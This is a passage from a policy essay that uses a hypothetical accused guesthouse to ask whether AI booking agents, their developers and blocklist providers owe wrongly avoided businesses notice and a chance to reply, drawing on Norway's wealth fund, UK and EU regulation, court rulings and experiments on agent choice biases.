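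The owner could use software to answer, but then 2,000 pairs of programs would exchange messages about an accusation that neither side had investigated. The results would probably vary by agent, given how inconsistent models were in Visa's shopping tests.

A better notice would combine the messages. It could say that agents from one company left the guesthouse out of 2,000 searches last month because users had asked them to avoid lodgings accused of racial discrimination, and that most of the agents relied on the same newspaper article. The owner could read this in a minute and reply once, and it would not identify any traveller. But only the developer could write it, since no traveller or agent sees the other searches. Notice therefore works best when the developer sends it instead of the agents.

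Individual travellers could still have a modest moral duty to reconsider. If the newspaper withdraws its story, the agent can tell the traveller and ask whether to keep avoiding the guesthouse. Answering takes a few seconds and reveals nothing to the owner.

### Norway's fund and other large principals

The reasons for excusing households apply much less to organisations with money and staff. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil and gas income and is worth about $2.3 trillion, ran an elaborate procedure for companies it might exclude on ethical grounds. Selling a company's shares is similar to refusing to book a room because both withhold investment or spending over alleged wrongdoing, although the company whose shares are sold doesn't lose a customer.

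Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended exclusions, and Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, made the decisions. The Council describes the process in *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. It had to let companies under assessment present information and views early on, and tell them which matters might count against them. A company could also comment on a draft if the Council was about to recommend excluding it for its conduct or placing it under observation. Norges Bank published its decisions and the Council published its recommendations, so outsiders could read the reasons.

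From 2015 to 2025 the Council assessed more than 1,000 cases and contacted about 60 companies a year. On its recommendation, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies and placed 23 under observation, normally for four years. The Council also reviewed the excluded companies every year, and 20 had their exclusions revoked during the period.

All this takes money. The Council's work plan, *Virksomhetsplan for 2026* (Etikkrådet, 2026), gives a budget of 20.3 million kroner and a staff of nine. Divided among 60 companies contacted a year, that is about 340,000 kroner each, excluding some costs that the finance ministry covers. Even with this budget, the Council gives priority to the most serious cases.

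The procedure did not protect the fund from political trouble. In the summer of 2025, the fund sold its shares in the US machinery maker Caterpillar and several Israeli companies after the Council warned of an unacceptable risk that the companies were contributing to serious human rights violations. The Trump administration protested the Caterpillar sale. In November, the Norwegian parliament voted to suspend the Council's recommendations while a commission reviewed the rules. The Norwegian government denied that it was worried about upsetting the United States, where the fund holds more than half of its assets.

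Under interim rules from 7 November 2025, the Council still investigates companies but sends Norges Bank unpublished risk assessments. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Council on Ethics*, Norges Bank makes no decisions on exclusion or observation in the meantime and follows up with companies through its ordinary work as a shareholder. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reported in October 2026 that the fund had made no divestments since the suspension.

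The commission reported the same month and proposed ending the Council's right to recommend exclusions, though the Council would still analyse risks. According to Income Magazine's *Fondul suveran al Norvegiei, de 2.300 de miliarde de dolari, ar putea*, the commission also warned that other countries might increasingly see exclusions as political decisions by the Norwegian government and retaliate. The Council's head, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the changes passed. ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) quotes his view that the old model made exclusions consistent and predictable and helped keep politics out of them. Parliament is due to vote in mid-2027.

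If a foreign government's protest can cause this much trouble for a $2.3 trillion fund, households have good reason to fear retaliation from an angry owner. But the dispute is a weak argument against hearing companies before excluding them, because the Trump administration objected to the sale of the shares, and the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, has said that publishing the reasons for divestments posed dilemmas. A buyer can give the guesthouse its reasons privately, which also spares an innocent guesthouse from seeing the accusation published again.

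Suppose that 20 of the guesthouse's 50 missing bookings came from one university, whose travel office told its booking agent to avoid lodgings accused of discrimination. At $60 profit per booking, the guesthouse loses $1,200 a month. The university made one decision, and at least one employee knows the reason for it, so the university can explain 40 percent of the loss in one letter without revealing any employee's beliefs. It should give notice and consider the guesthouse's reply, because the excuses available to a household don't apply to it.

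The university should not copy Norway's timing, though. The Council's investigations took months or years, during which the fund kept its shares. A university that kept booking for that long might send a Black employee to a guesthouse that turns them away. It could instead stop booking at once, write to the owner the same day and decide within two weeks. If the accusation is false, the guesthouse loses about ten bookings, or $600 in profit, before the university resumes booking.

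The case is even stronger when the agent works for a city or a government agency. Constitutional due process binds public bodies, although a guesthouse with no contract may struggle to show that it had any right to the city's business. A city's refusal also looks more like an official finding of guilt than a tourist's does, so the city has another reason to hear from the owner before refusing when no employee is at risk.

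The duty should depend on both how much an organisation buys and whether it has a standing rule about which businesses to avoid. Being a company or a public body should not be enough, because a plumbing firm that books two rooms a year is in much the same position as a family on holiday. US credit law already requires lenders and others who reject people because of a credit report to tell them so, but most of those organisations have staff to handle the letters.

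Large buyers might respond to this duty by not writing their rules down, or by leaving the developer's default rule in place and claiming ignorance. Thompson's point that negligent ignorance is no excuse is a reasonable answer. An employer that sets up an agent for thousands of staff should read the settings first, though a tourist looking for a room on Friday can't be expected to. The university's letter would still leave 30 missing bookings unexplained. If those came from households, the guesthouse would need notice from someone else.

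## Placing the duty on the company that builds the agent

The agent developer could explain most of those missing bookings because its own servers handled the searches. If it keeps records, it can send the owner one combined notice. If agent bookings reach the guesthouse through three developers, the owner gets three notices, which is manageable.

In case B, where a default rule excludes lodgings that face an open accusation, the developer can also stop agents from avoiding the guesthouse. If 45 of the 50 travellers never opened their settings, the developer can restore $2,700 a month in profit with a single exemption.

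Giving notice should take the developer little effort. Its software has to work out which lodgings the rule excludes, so the developer either has a list of names or could easily produce one. It could write to each business when the name first appears on the list, identify the accusation and say where to contest it. Finding out whether the accusation is true is much harder, and a software company has no special skill at it.

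Case A is different because the travellers made up their own minds. The developer can tell the owner that people are avoiding the guesthouse, but it shouldn't overrule them just because the owner writes a convincing letter. At most, it should show them the owner's reply and let them decide. It also has to avoid revealing who gave the instruction when only a few travellers did. If only one traveller told an agent to avoid the guesthouse in June, and the front desk turned away one Black guest that month, the owner could guess who it was. The developer could wait until, say, 20 travellers have given the instruction before it sends a notice, though some owners would then never learn of small losses.

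### When every agent makes the same mistake

The developer's reach also gives it a stronger moral duty than a traveller has. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman ask when an arbitrary decision by an algorithm wrongs the person it affects. If a hiring program rejects an applicant because of a quirk in its training data that has nothing to do with the job, they think that one rejection is usually not a moral wrong. The employer may be choosing badly, but the applicant had no right to the job and can try elsewhere.

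If many employers use the same program, or different programs built on the same data, the same meaningless pattern can count against an applicant at every one of them and close off a whole line of work. Creel and Hellman regard this systematic exclusion from a broad range of opportunities as the serious wrong.

Creel and Hellman's argument fits the guesthouse imperfectly. The guesthouse still gets 140 bookings a month by other routes, so it isn't shut out everywhere. The argument would be much stronger if agents handled nearly all hotel bookings. A default rule against accused lodgings also isn't arbitrary, since travellers have a good reason to avoid discrimination. The rule goes wrong only when the accusation is false. In that case, their worry about repetition seems to apply to mistakes as well as quirks, because an innocent owner loses the same bookings either way, but it doesn't apply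 to an owner who did discriminate.

The remedy they suggest is less useful here. They would break up the pattern, for instance by adding randomness, so that someone rejected by one system has a chance with the next. A developer could apply its default rule in a random half of searches. The guesthouse would then lose about 25 bookings a month instead of 50, even if nobody investigated the accusation. But if the accusation is true, the developer would be sending some travellers to a place that may turn them away because of their race, so it would do better to have someone investigate.

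### How much the choice depends on the model

A mistake by one developer spreads less if other developers' agents choose differently. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured such differences with a mock online shop. They copied eight Amazon listings for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent saw the eight listings for a product in a grid of two rows and four columns, and they told it to pick one that would suit a typical person.

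The models often chose differently. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25 percent. In some categories the agents mostly chose a few products, and they never picked certain brands of stapler.

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the page for each kind of product. They shuffled the positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and added tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices. It gives each product *j* a score *U* and turns the scores into probabilities:

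P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)].

Each feature of a listing raises or lowers the product's score, and adding β to the score multiplies the odds that the agent chooses the product by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The table shows how three changes would affect a product that an agent otherwise chooses 10 percent of the time.

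| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position on the page also mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and its choices among products shifted substantially. A business could therefore lose agent orders on the day of an update even though nobody had made a decision about that business.

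Newer models have since replaced the ones these figures describe. In a poster on a later version of the study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found that models differ in what they choose and in how they respond to position, and that they penalise sponsored listings and reward the platform's endorsement. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports that agents' choices also shifted substantially in a separate experiment that varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop.

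Given Creel and Hellman's argument, the disagreement between models is mildly reassuring. If each model has its own quirks, a guesthouse that one ranks unfairly low may do well with another. That reassurance disappears when every agent reads the same blocklist or newspaper story.

The 2025 experiment does not show that agents avoid businesses on ethical grounds. No listing carried an accusation of wrongdoing, and the agent could not search the web for one. It also chose among products in a single shop, for a shopper who had stated no values. The closest thing to bad news about a product was a lower star rating, which is mostly a judgement of quality.

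The logit model can still give a sense of scale. The guesthouse's agent bookings fell from 60 to 10. If agents rarely chose it to begin with, a fall that large would take a change in score of about ln(1/6) = −1.8. The "Overall Pick" tag raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores by 1.9. An old accusation could lower the guesthouse's score by a similar amount without any rule telling the agent to exclude it, although the experiment didn't test this.

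### The UK's rules for Google search

Google, a large AI developer, will soon have duties of notice and reply in its search business. On 17 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed rules on how Google ranks unpaid search results. The rules come into force on 17 December. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the duties, and its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains the reasons for them. The CMA could impose these rules because in October 2025 it had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, a legal category for the most powerful digital firms.

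The rules protect "publishers", which means anyone who puts content on the web. A guesthouse with a website qualifies even if it has no contract with Google and has never bought an advertisement. It gets four kinds of protection:

- Google must publish information before it makes an important change to its ranking. It must do so at least 30 business days ahead if website owners could act to soften the effect. The minimum is 15 business days for other changes that may shift rankings significantly and that Google can explain.
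- When Google takes a "manual action" against a site, such as a penalty under its spam policy, the owner can ask it to reconsider and must get a substantive answer. The CMA's guidance sets a standard of 14 business days.
- If Google has manually removed the site from its search index, the owner can also take the dispute to an outside settlement process.
- Owners can tell Google that a change is harming a UK market. If at least 50 of them do so within 30 business days of the change taking effect, Google has 15 business days to send the details to the CMA.

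The last process excludes complaints that are only about one site's change in rank relative to another, and complaints about the policy behind a change. Google had objected that the CMA's original proposal could require Google to log every complaint about any ranking change, which it called unworkable. It asked the CMA to exclude complaints about relative rank and suggested a threshold of 50 complaints. The CMA agreed to both in substance, but did not adopt Google's condition that the 50 complaints raise similar issues. The CMA also decided to judge a change's effect on markets itself, after first planning to have Google do so.

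Google has a point about volume. Whenever one site moves up a page of results, another moves down, so every change gives some owners a reason to complain. There is often no correct answer to whether a site deserves to be third or ninth. But Google's objection is weaker when the complaint is about a false accusation. Whether a guesthouse turned someone away on a particular night is a question of fact that a reviewer may be able to answer by looking into it.

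Suppose Google's AI search began ranking lodgings lower if they were accused of discrimination, and some of the guesthouse's customers search from the UK. The owner might learn about the policy three weeks before it took effect, but from a public announcement that doesn't mention the guesthouse. Once the policy was in effect, a letter saying "the accusation against us is false" would probably achieve little, because the feedback process is about harm to a market. Google would have to report the complaints to the CMA if 50 wrongly accused guesthouses noticed the drop and complained within about six weeks, but not if only 40 did.

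The guesthouse owner would be better off if a Google employee had removed the site by hand. The owner could then expect an answer within 14 business days, though by then the guesthouse would have lost nearly $2,000 in profit at its usual rate. If the answer was no, the owner could appeal to someone outside Google. Several respondents to the CMA's consultation wanted outside appeals for more kinds of dispute, but the CMA limited them to manual removals.

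This leaves a gap in case D, where software lowers the guesthouse's rank and no employee looks at it. It also gives a company that dislikes appeals a reason to automate decisions its staff used to make. A rule for shopping agents could avoid both problems by giving a business the right to a reply whenever it loses a substantial number of proposals because of an allegation, however the developer's system produced that result.

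The rules cover Google's unpaid search results, including those in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its two main AI search features, but not shopping agents in general. In May 2026 Google announced that it was building AI agents into search, and the CMA expects the rules to apply to generative AI there as well. But a developer such as OpenAI or Meta would have no duties under them when its own agent books a room. Extending the rules would require designating more companies or passing a new law, and the CMA's power depends on a company having strategic market status, which most agent developers would lack.

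### The EU's rules and the missing contract

Under the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, an online marketplace or booking site that restricts or suspends a business must give that business its reasons by the time the measure takes effect. It must cite the specific facts, including the content of any third-party complaint, and the contract term on which it relies. Before ending its service to a business, it must normally give reasons 30 days ahead. All but small platforms must also run a free internal complaint system.

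This is close to what the guesthouse needs, but the duties depend on a contract between the platform and the business. A guesthouse has a contract with the booking site that lists its rooms, and usually has none with the company whose agent reads the site and recommends somewhere else. The owner is entitled to reasons if the booking site suspends the listing. The Regulation probably gives the owner no right to an explanation when an agent ignores the listing, even though the loss may be just as large.

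Some businesses sign up with an agent developer so that its agents can place orders through a commerce protocol, and they may have a contract that brings them under the Regulation. But most agent orders on Forter's network go through ordinary web pages, where the agent needs no agreement with the seller. The Regulation would therefore tend to protect businesses that have already made themselves easy for agents to use. Even those businesses might have to argue that a lower ranking counts as a restriction.

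The Regulation's rules on search engines apply even if a site has no contract with the search engine. A search engine must publish the main factors that determine its ranking. If it lowers or removes a particular site because someone complained, it must let the site's owner inspect the complaint. Applied to agents, this duty would let the guesthouse's owner read the accusation, often the hardest thing to obtain. But it covers only services that search, in principle, all websites, so an agent that looks for rooms on one booking site would fall outside it. It also wouldn't cover an accusation that the agent found by itself in a newspaper.

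The Regulation may not last, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Some provisions that other laws rely on would remain for a transition period. The Commission argued that newer laws, notably the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, now cover much of the same ground. The repeal will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to give reasons and handle complaints, and the number of complaints they receive is a reason for caution about extending such duties to agents. But its duties concern content and accounts that a platform hosts, so it also fits poorly with an agent that only recommends another guesthouse.

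### False statements about a business

An agent may also tell the traveller something false about the guesthouse, which raises the separate question of defamation, the law on false statements that damage a reputation. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview. Wolf River says the summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. It says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it is seeking more than $100 million. At the end of 2025 the case was still pending, and no court had decided whether Google was liable.

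The alleged facts are close to case D. Nobody at Google seems to have decided to accuse Wolf River, and a customer who believed the summary had an obvious reason to go elsewhere. If Wolf River wins, developers will have a strong reason to correct false accusations once a business reports them. If it loses, the reason may matter a good deal, because a ruling that Google wasn't careless would leave more room for later claims than a ruling that nobody can sue over AI summaries.

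Either way, defamation law would not help a guesthouse that agents silently leave out. A claim requires a false statement to someone other than the business, and an agent that proposes four other places without mentioning the guesthouse has said nothing about it. The threat of lawsuits could make things worse for owners, because the company's easiest precaution is to stop its agents from giving travellers their reasons. The guesthouse would lose the same bookings, and travellers would never hear the accusation, which one of them might have passed on to the owner.

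A developer that fears being sued can write to the guesthouse's owner more safely than it can warn travellers about the place. In defamation law, repeating an accusation only to the person accused doesn't normally count as publishing it.

### When the developer does not know why

The developer's advantages are clearest when it wrote a rule. In case D, where an old story influenced the model, the developer may not know why its agents stopped proposing the guesthouse. A language model ranks businesses using a very large number of learned quantities, none of which is labelled "discrimination complaint". The developer could ask the model for an explanation, but the answer might be plausible and have little to do with the actual cause.

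The method of Allouah and colleagues suggests a better approach. They varied several features of the page at random and estimated how much each one affected the choice, without looking inside the models. When a guesthouse asks why it has lost bookings, a developer could run a simpler test that varies only one thing. It could run the same request 100 times with the old story among the search results and 100 times without it. If the agent proposed the guesthouse in 5 of the runs with the story and 30 of the runs without it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer could tell the owner with some confidence that the story was responsible. The test would need many runs because agents are inconsistent, as Visa's tests showed.

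The test is less informative if the model learned the story during training, because the developer can't temporarily remove it. The developer could replace the guesthouse's name with an invented one and see whether the agent proposes the guesthouse more often. But that would also hide any good reputation the guesthouse has, so the result would be harder to interpret. No test of this kind can establish whether the accusation is true.

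Even a developer that knows why its agent avoids a business may not be able to fix the problem by instructing the agent to disregard old accusations. When Allouah and colleagues told their agents to ignore a product's position on the page, the agents still favoured certain positions almost as much. Telling them to give priority to price did make them more sensitive to price. Because an instruction about accusations might or might not work, the developer would have to repeat the test after adding it, or remove the story from the search results before the model reads them.

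A developer that can run such tests has little excuse for saying it doesn't know. But it can't reasonably be expected to test every business in the world for harm from old stories. In case D, the duty should probably start when a business asks and can point to a story or a sudden drop in guests. Many owners will never ask, though, because they don't know that agents used to send them guests.

### Agents that nobody supplies as a service

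Some agents aren't run by a company that could send a notice. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose maker has released the files that run it, and combine it with free software that searches the web and fills in forms. Neither the model's maker nor the volunteers who wrote the software see the searches, and the volunteers may not know who uses their software. If 5 of the 50 missing bookings came from such agents, nobody could report those five to the owner.

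Lawmakers could still make the model's maker responsible, but to comply it would have to monitor its users' computers, a serious invasion of privacy for the sake of $300 a month in profit. Making the volunteers responsible would mostly discourage people from sharing software. The duty makes more sense for a company that runs an agent for other people, because it has the records and can change the service. An organisation that runs an agent for its own staff is a principal, and if it is as large as the university, it can write to the guesthouse itself.

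The gap matters little while few people run their own agents to book rooms, though it could grow if travellers who object to appeals moved to agents that don't offer them. People who run their own agents tend to have firm views about how the software should behave, so their choices are closer to case A than to a default rule.

The problem is harder when one company builds the agent and another supplies the model. The builder can add an exemption for the guesthouse but may be unable to change what the model learned in training. The owner shouldn't have to find out how the two companies divide the work. Since the builder chose the model, it should answer the owner and get any help it needs from the supplier under their contract.

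### When the developer profits from the avoidance

The most awkward objection is that a developer may earn more if the appeal fails. Suppose it gets a 10 percent commission from rival lodgings and nothing from the guesthouse. If the 50 missing guests each month spend one night with those rivals at $150, the developer earns $750 a month. It would give up that income by granting the appeal. An advertiser could also press the developer to treat its listings more leniently than a competitor's.

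The danger is greatest when the developer is also a seller. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* warns that a shopping platform's agent may never show a competitor's product, even when it suits the customer better. Customers may still find the agent helpful because they don't see what it left out. Such a platform could use an accusation of discrimination as a respectable reason to drop a rival it already wanted to drop.

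All three models in the table above marked down sponsored products, but this doesn't show that agents resist commercial pressure in general, because the models were reacting to a word on the page. A developer's own deals with retailers needn't appear on the page. The developer could build them into the agent's instructions or the order of its search results.

The CMA dealt with this problem by barring Google from considering certain facts about a site when it ranks unpaid results. Google may not consider whether the site advertises with it, has another commercial arrangement with it or has exercised legal rights against it. Google must also judge its own products by the same criteria as everyone else's, except that it may spend up to six months testing where a new search feature belongs. A similar ban for shopping agents would protect a guesthouse that refuses to pay commission and stop a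 developer from punishing an owner for appealing.

A ban is only useful if someone can tell when a company breaks it. The CMA first proposed an independent audit of Google's ranking processes, which several publishers supported. Google called an independent audit unnecessary and inefficient, and offered to do the audit itself under the CMA's oversight. The CMA settled for an implementation plan and regular reports from Google, while keeping the power to demand information and commission experts. At first, the CMA will therefore rely heavily on what Google tells it.

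Outsiders can do some of the checking without the company's help. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards on which developers or independent evaluators would report how each agent responds to position, price and endorsements. An evaluator could also test how agents respond to accusations. It could invent two guesthouses with the same complaint against them, have only one pay the developer commission, and compare how often the agent proposes each. A large gap would be good evidence that the commission had affected the ranking.

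An outsider can check a claim such as "our default rule excluded you" by repeating the search, which makes the developer's notices easier to trust. Repeating the search can't show whether an accusation about what happened at the guesthouse's front desk is true. If the developer earns money from the guesthouse's rivals, it isn't a neutral judge of that accusation, so someone else should decide the appeal and the developer should have to apply the result.

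## Placing the duty on ratings and blocklist providers

In case C, where agents avoid the guesthouse because it is on a blocklist, the list provider may be better placed than the developer to decide an appeal. It usually has the original complaint and may be able to write to the person who made it. A developer that uses the list may have only the guesthouse's name and a code meaning "racial discrimination". If the owner has proof that the guesthouse was closed for repairs on the night of the alleged incident, the provider can check it against the date on the complaint.

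The provider also made the allegation, or at least repeated it to companies likely to act on it, and anyone who does that should be ready to explain how they know.

Appealing to the blocklist provider also saves the owner work. Suppose ten developers use the blocklist, and each one's agents account for five of the 50 missing bookings. The owner would have to win an appeal to each developer to recover all 50, but one successful appeal to the provider could do the same, as long as the developers check the current list and not an old copy.

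List providers have their own biases. A campaign group, for example, may feel loyal to the people who complained. But a provider usually earns nothing from rival guesthouses, so it has less to gain from wrongly refusing an appeal than a developer that takes commission from them.

### When a score counts as a decision

A list provider can argue that it only supplies information and others decide how to use it. The German credit agency SCHUFA made this argument to a woman known in court papers as OQ, after a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96 percent according to the legal scholar Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that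 its business partners made the actual decisions.

The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to court. Her case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which prohibits certain automated decisions about people unless an exception applies. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three of the article's conditions:

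- There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling.
- The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score itself had a significant effect.

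Producing a score is therefore itself a decision when lenders "draw strongly" on it. The Court also chose this reading to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the bank couldn't give her one because a lender generally doesn't have the information behind the score. Where the law permits an automated decision, the person affected must at least be able to get human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

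The guesthouse owner could face the same gap if the developer doesn't have the evidence and the provider says it never dropped anybody. The Court's reasoning answers that excuse well, because an entry that nearly always makes a business lose its agent bookings does much more than provide information.

The judgment would help few guesthouses, though. Article 22 protects natural persons, so an owner who trades under their own name might be able to rely on it, but a company could not. The decision must also be automated, so a volunteer who reads complaints and adds names to a list by hand isn't profiling anyone in this sense, however closely agents follow the list. Software that scans newspapers and gives each owner a "discrimination risk" score would be much closer to SCHUFA's credit scoring.

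Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank relies on it alone and not when another also considers other factors. The agency can't know in advance how everyone will use its scores, yet some of its duties to inform people begin before it processes their data. As one solution, he suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and he notes that US credit reporting law already requires agencies to disclose scores however they are later used.

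That solution would suit a company that sells a discrimination list to agent developers, because the company should expect agents to act on the list. It would be unfair to a local newspaper whose archive an agent happens to search. The newspaper may owe the guesthouse a correction if its story is wrong, but it didn't publish the story to advise agents on where people should stay.

### The EU's rules for ESG ratings

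The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) requires providers of ESG ratings to give notice and handle complaints. These ratings grade organisations on environmental, social and human rights, or governance matters, mostly for investors. Since 2 July 2026, a provider has had to notify a company at least two full working days before issuing the company's first rating, so that the company can point out factual errors. If the company asks, the provider must give it the data on which the rating relies, free of charge. The company has no right to influence the provider's method or the outcome.

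Two working days give a company very little time to respond. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the providers, says in *Scope of two working day notification period* (2026) that this period covers only the notice and the company's request for the data. The provider may allow more time for checking but can also issue the rating without waiting for comments. In *Obligation to consider issuer feedback* (2025), ESMA says a provider should carefully consider any comments it receives before issuing the rating, but doesn't have to change the rating. If a notice reached the guesthouse on a Thursday afternoon, the rating could appear the following Tuesday, and an owner busy with weekend guests might miss the chance to respond.

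When a company has no designated contact, ESMA (2025) expects the provider to look for a channel likely to reach the right person, and to use a general mailbox only after taking reasonable steps to find something better. A ten-room guesthouse, unlike a large company with a press office, may have only a general mailbox.

The duty's most serious weakness for an accused business is that it applies only before the first rating. A guesthouse rated well in 2027 would get no advance warning if the provider lowered its rating in 2029 because of a false accusation. A company with an older rating may do better, because ESMA tells providers in *Application of two working day notification period* (2025) to offer a fact-check at least once when they update a rating from before July 2026.

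After publication, a company can complain about factual errors, the data sources, how the provider applied its method, or whether the rating fairly represents the company. Staff who helped decide the rating can't run the inquiry. The provider must investigate promptly and fairly and report the outcome within "a reasonable period of time", but it has no fixed deadline and doesn't have to suspend the rating in the meantime. If a reasonable period meant three months, the guesthouse would lose $9,000 in profit while it waited. ESMA can fine a provider that ignores complaints, but the law is not meant to interfere with the content of ratings, so ESMA is unlikely to change the rating.

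A separate channel lets other people, such as a guest or a neighbour, send a "reasoned concern" if they give their name and position. All but small providers must try to reply within 30 working days. Every provider subject to the full rules must keep its records for at least five years, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct how it reached the rating. This record-keeping duty may be the most useful one in a dispute about one night at a front desk.

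It is too early to tell how well the rules work. Mondaq's *ESG Ratings Regulation* reports that ESMA had not authorised any providers by the day the rules began to apply, and that existing providers had until 2 November 2026 to submit applications.

### How long to wait before listing a business

A longer notice period would give innocent owners a better chance to respond, but it would also delay the warning to travellers. Suppose a provider plans to list 100 lodgings, of which 85 are guilty, and each guilty one turns away two of the guests that agents send it each month. Waiting two days before publishing would mean that about

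85 × 2 × (2/30) = 11 guests

are refused a room without a warning. Waiting two weeks would raise this to about 79.

Waiting the extra 12 days therefore means that 68 more people are refused a room. If that time let the provider clear five more innocent lodgings, each of which would otherwise have lost $18,000 over six months, the owners would save $90,000, or about $1,300 for each extra refusal. If being turned away because of race is worse than losing $1,300, the longer wait does more harm than good. The result would change if guilty lodgings refused fewer people, or if most of the evidence came in after the first few days.

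For most accusations, a few days' notice before publication and a quick review afterward seem better than a long wait. Providers should give notice before any change that could make agents avoid the business, including a change to an existing entry.

### Whether the EU rules would cover a discrimination list

Racial discrimination is a social and human rights matter, and the definition of an ESG rating is not limited to ratings for investors. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, companies also use such ratings when choosing suppliers. But a list must meet several other conditions to count as an ESG rating.

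Under the Regulation, a rating must use an established method and a ranking system. ESMA's *Defined ranking system* (2026) says that a ranking system needs at least two ordered categories, including a highest and a lowest. The National Law Review's *And… Score! Asset Managers’ Proprietary ESG Scoring Under Pressure* (2026) warns asset managers that labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" could be enough. If a provider assesses every lodging in a town and marks each one "acceptable" or "avoid", it probably has a ranking system. If it only collects names from newspaper stories, it has made no judgement about the lodgings it leaves out, and can argue that its list is data, which the Regulation exempts. The recitals specifically mention datasets on ESG controversies.

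The provider must also issue ratings on a professional basis, which ESMA's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) describes as offering a professional or commercial service. Non-profit organisations are exempt if they publish for non-commercial purposes, but lose the exemption if they charge users for access or companies for taking part. The table shows how these rules would probably apply to invented lists.

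| List | Likely position under the EU rules |
|---|---|
| An EU company sells grades for lodgings, from A to E, to agent developers in the EU | Covered |
| An EU charity publishes the same grades for free | Exempt |
| The charity charges developers for access | Covered |
| An EU company sells a feed of complaints and court rulings with no grades | Probably exempt as data |
| A US company publishes grades on its website and has no EU subscribers | Outside the rules |

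Even a provider in the table's "covered" rows might not owe the guesthouse notice yet. Small providers in the EU can register for up to three years under a temporary regime that exempts them from the duties of notice and complaint handling. The guesthouse also has to be a legal person, such as a company, to count as something a provider rates. An owner who trades under their own name therefore gets no notice under these rules, though they might benefit from the SCHUFA judgment. A guesthouse that is a company can qualify for notice but can't rely on that judgment.

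The UK's rules will be even less useful for the guesthouse, because they broadly cover only ratings that are likely to influence an investment, not ones used to book a room. They take effect on 29 June 2028 and, according to The Legal 500's *FCA Publishes Final Rules For Regulation Of ESG Rating Providers* (2026), give companies at least two business days to consider the information before a first rating.

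The European Commission must evaluate the Regulation by 2 January 2029 and consider whether to include data providers. Including them would cover more lists, but the non-profit exemption would still be a poor fit for agents, because the number of agents that follow a list is a better guide to the harm it can do than whether anyone pays for it. A charity's free list could be exempt even if the guesthouse lost 50 bookings a month because of it, while a paid list with three subscribers could be covered.

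### What existing lists do

Many email services use blocklists to reject spam. When a message arrives, the receiving server can check whether the sender's internet address is on a blocklist. Since the server checks again for later messages, a deletion can take effect soon after the provider makes it. Senders normally get no notice before a listing, because a spammer with two days' warning could send millions of messages and move to another address.

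RFC 6471, a 2012 guide to running these lists from the Internet Research Task Force, focuses on what happens afterwards. It recommends that providers publish their criteria for adding and removing addresses, make listings temporary and give people a private way to ask for removal. Providers should answer within two days and must normally answer within seven. The guide is not law, so a provider can ignore it. But a seven-day deadline is much better for the guesthouse than a promise to answer within a reasonable period, because a week of avoidance costs it about $700 in profit. The reason for giving spammers no warning, that they can quickly move to a new address, doesn't apply to a guesthouse.

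Yelp, the US review site, comes closest to the guesthouse's situation. In October 2020 it introduced an alert for businesses accused of racist behaviour, which it puts on the business's page with a link to a news article. Yelp reserves this alert for cases with strong evidence of egregious conduct, such as an employee using a racist slur, and has a milder one for businesses that are only attracting unusual public attention. From 26 May to 30 September 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, Yelp placed more than 450 alerts on the pages of businesses connected with accusations of racism. That figure includes businesses that were the targets of racism, so it can't be used to estimate how many were accused, or how many were accused falsely.

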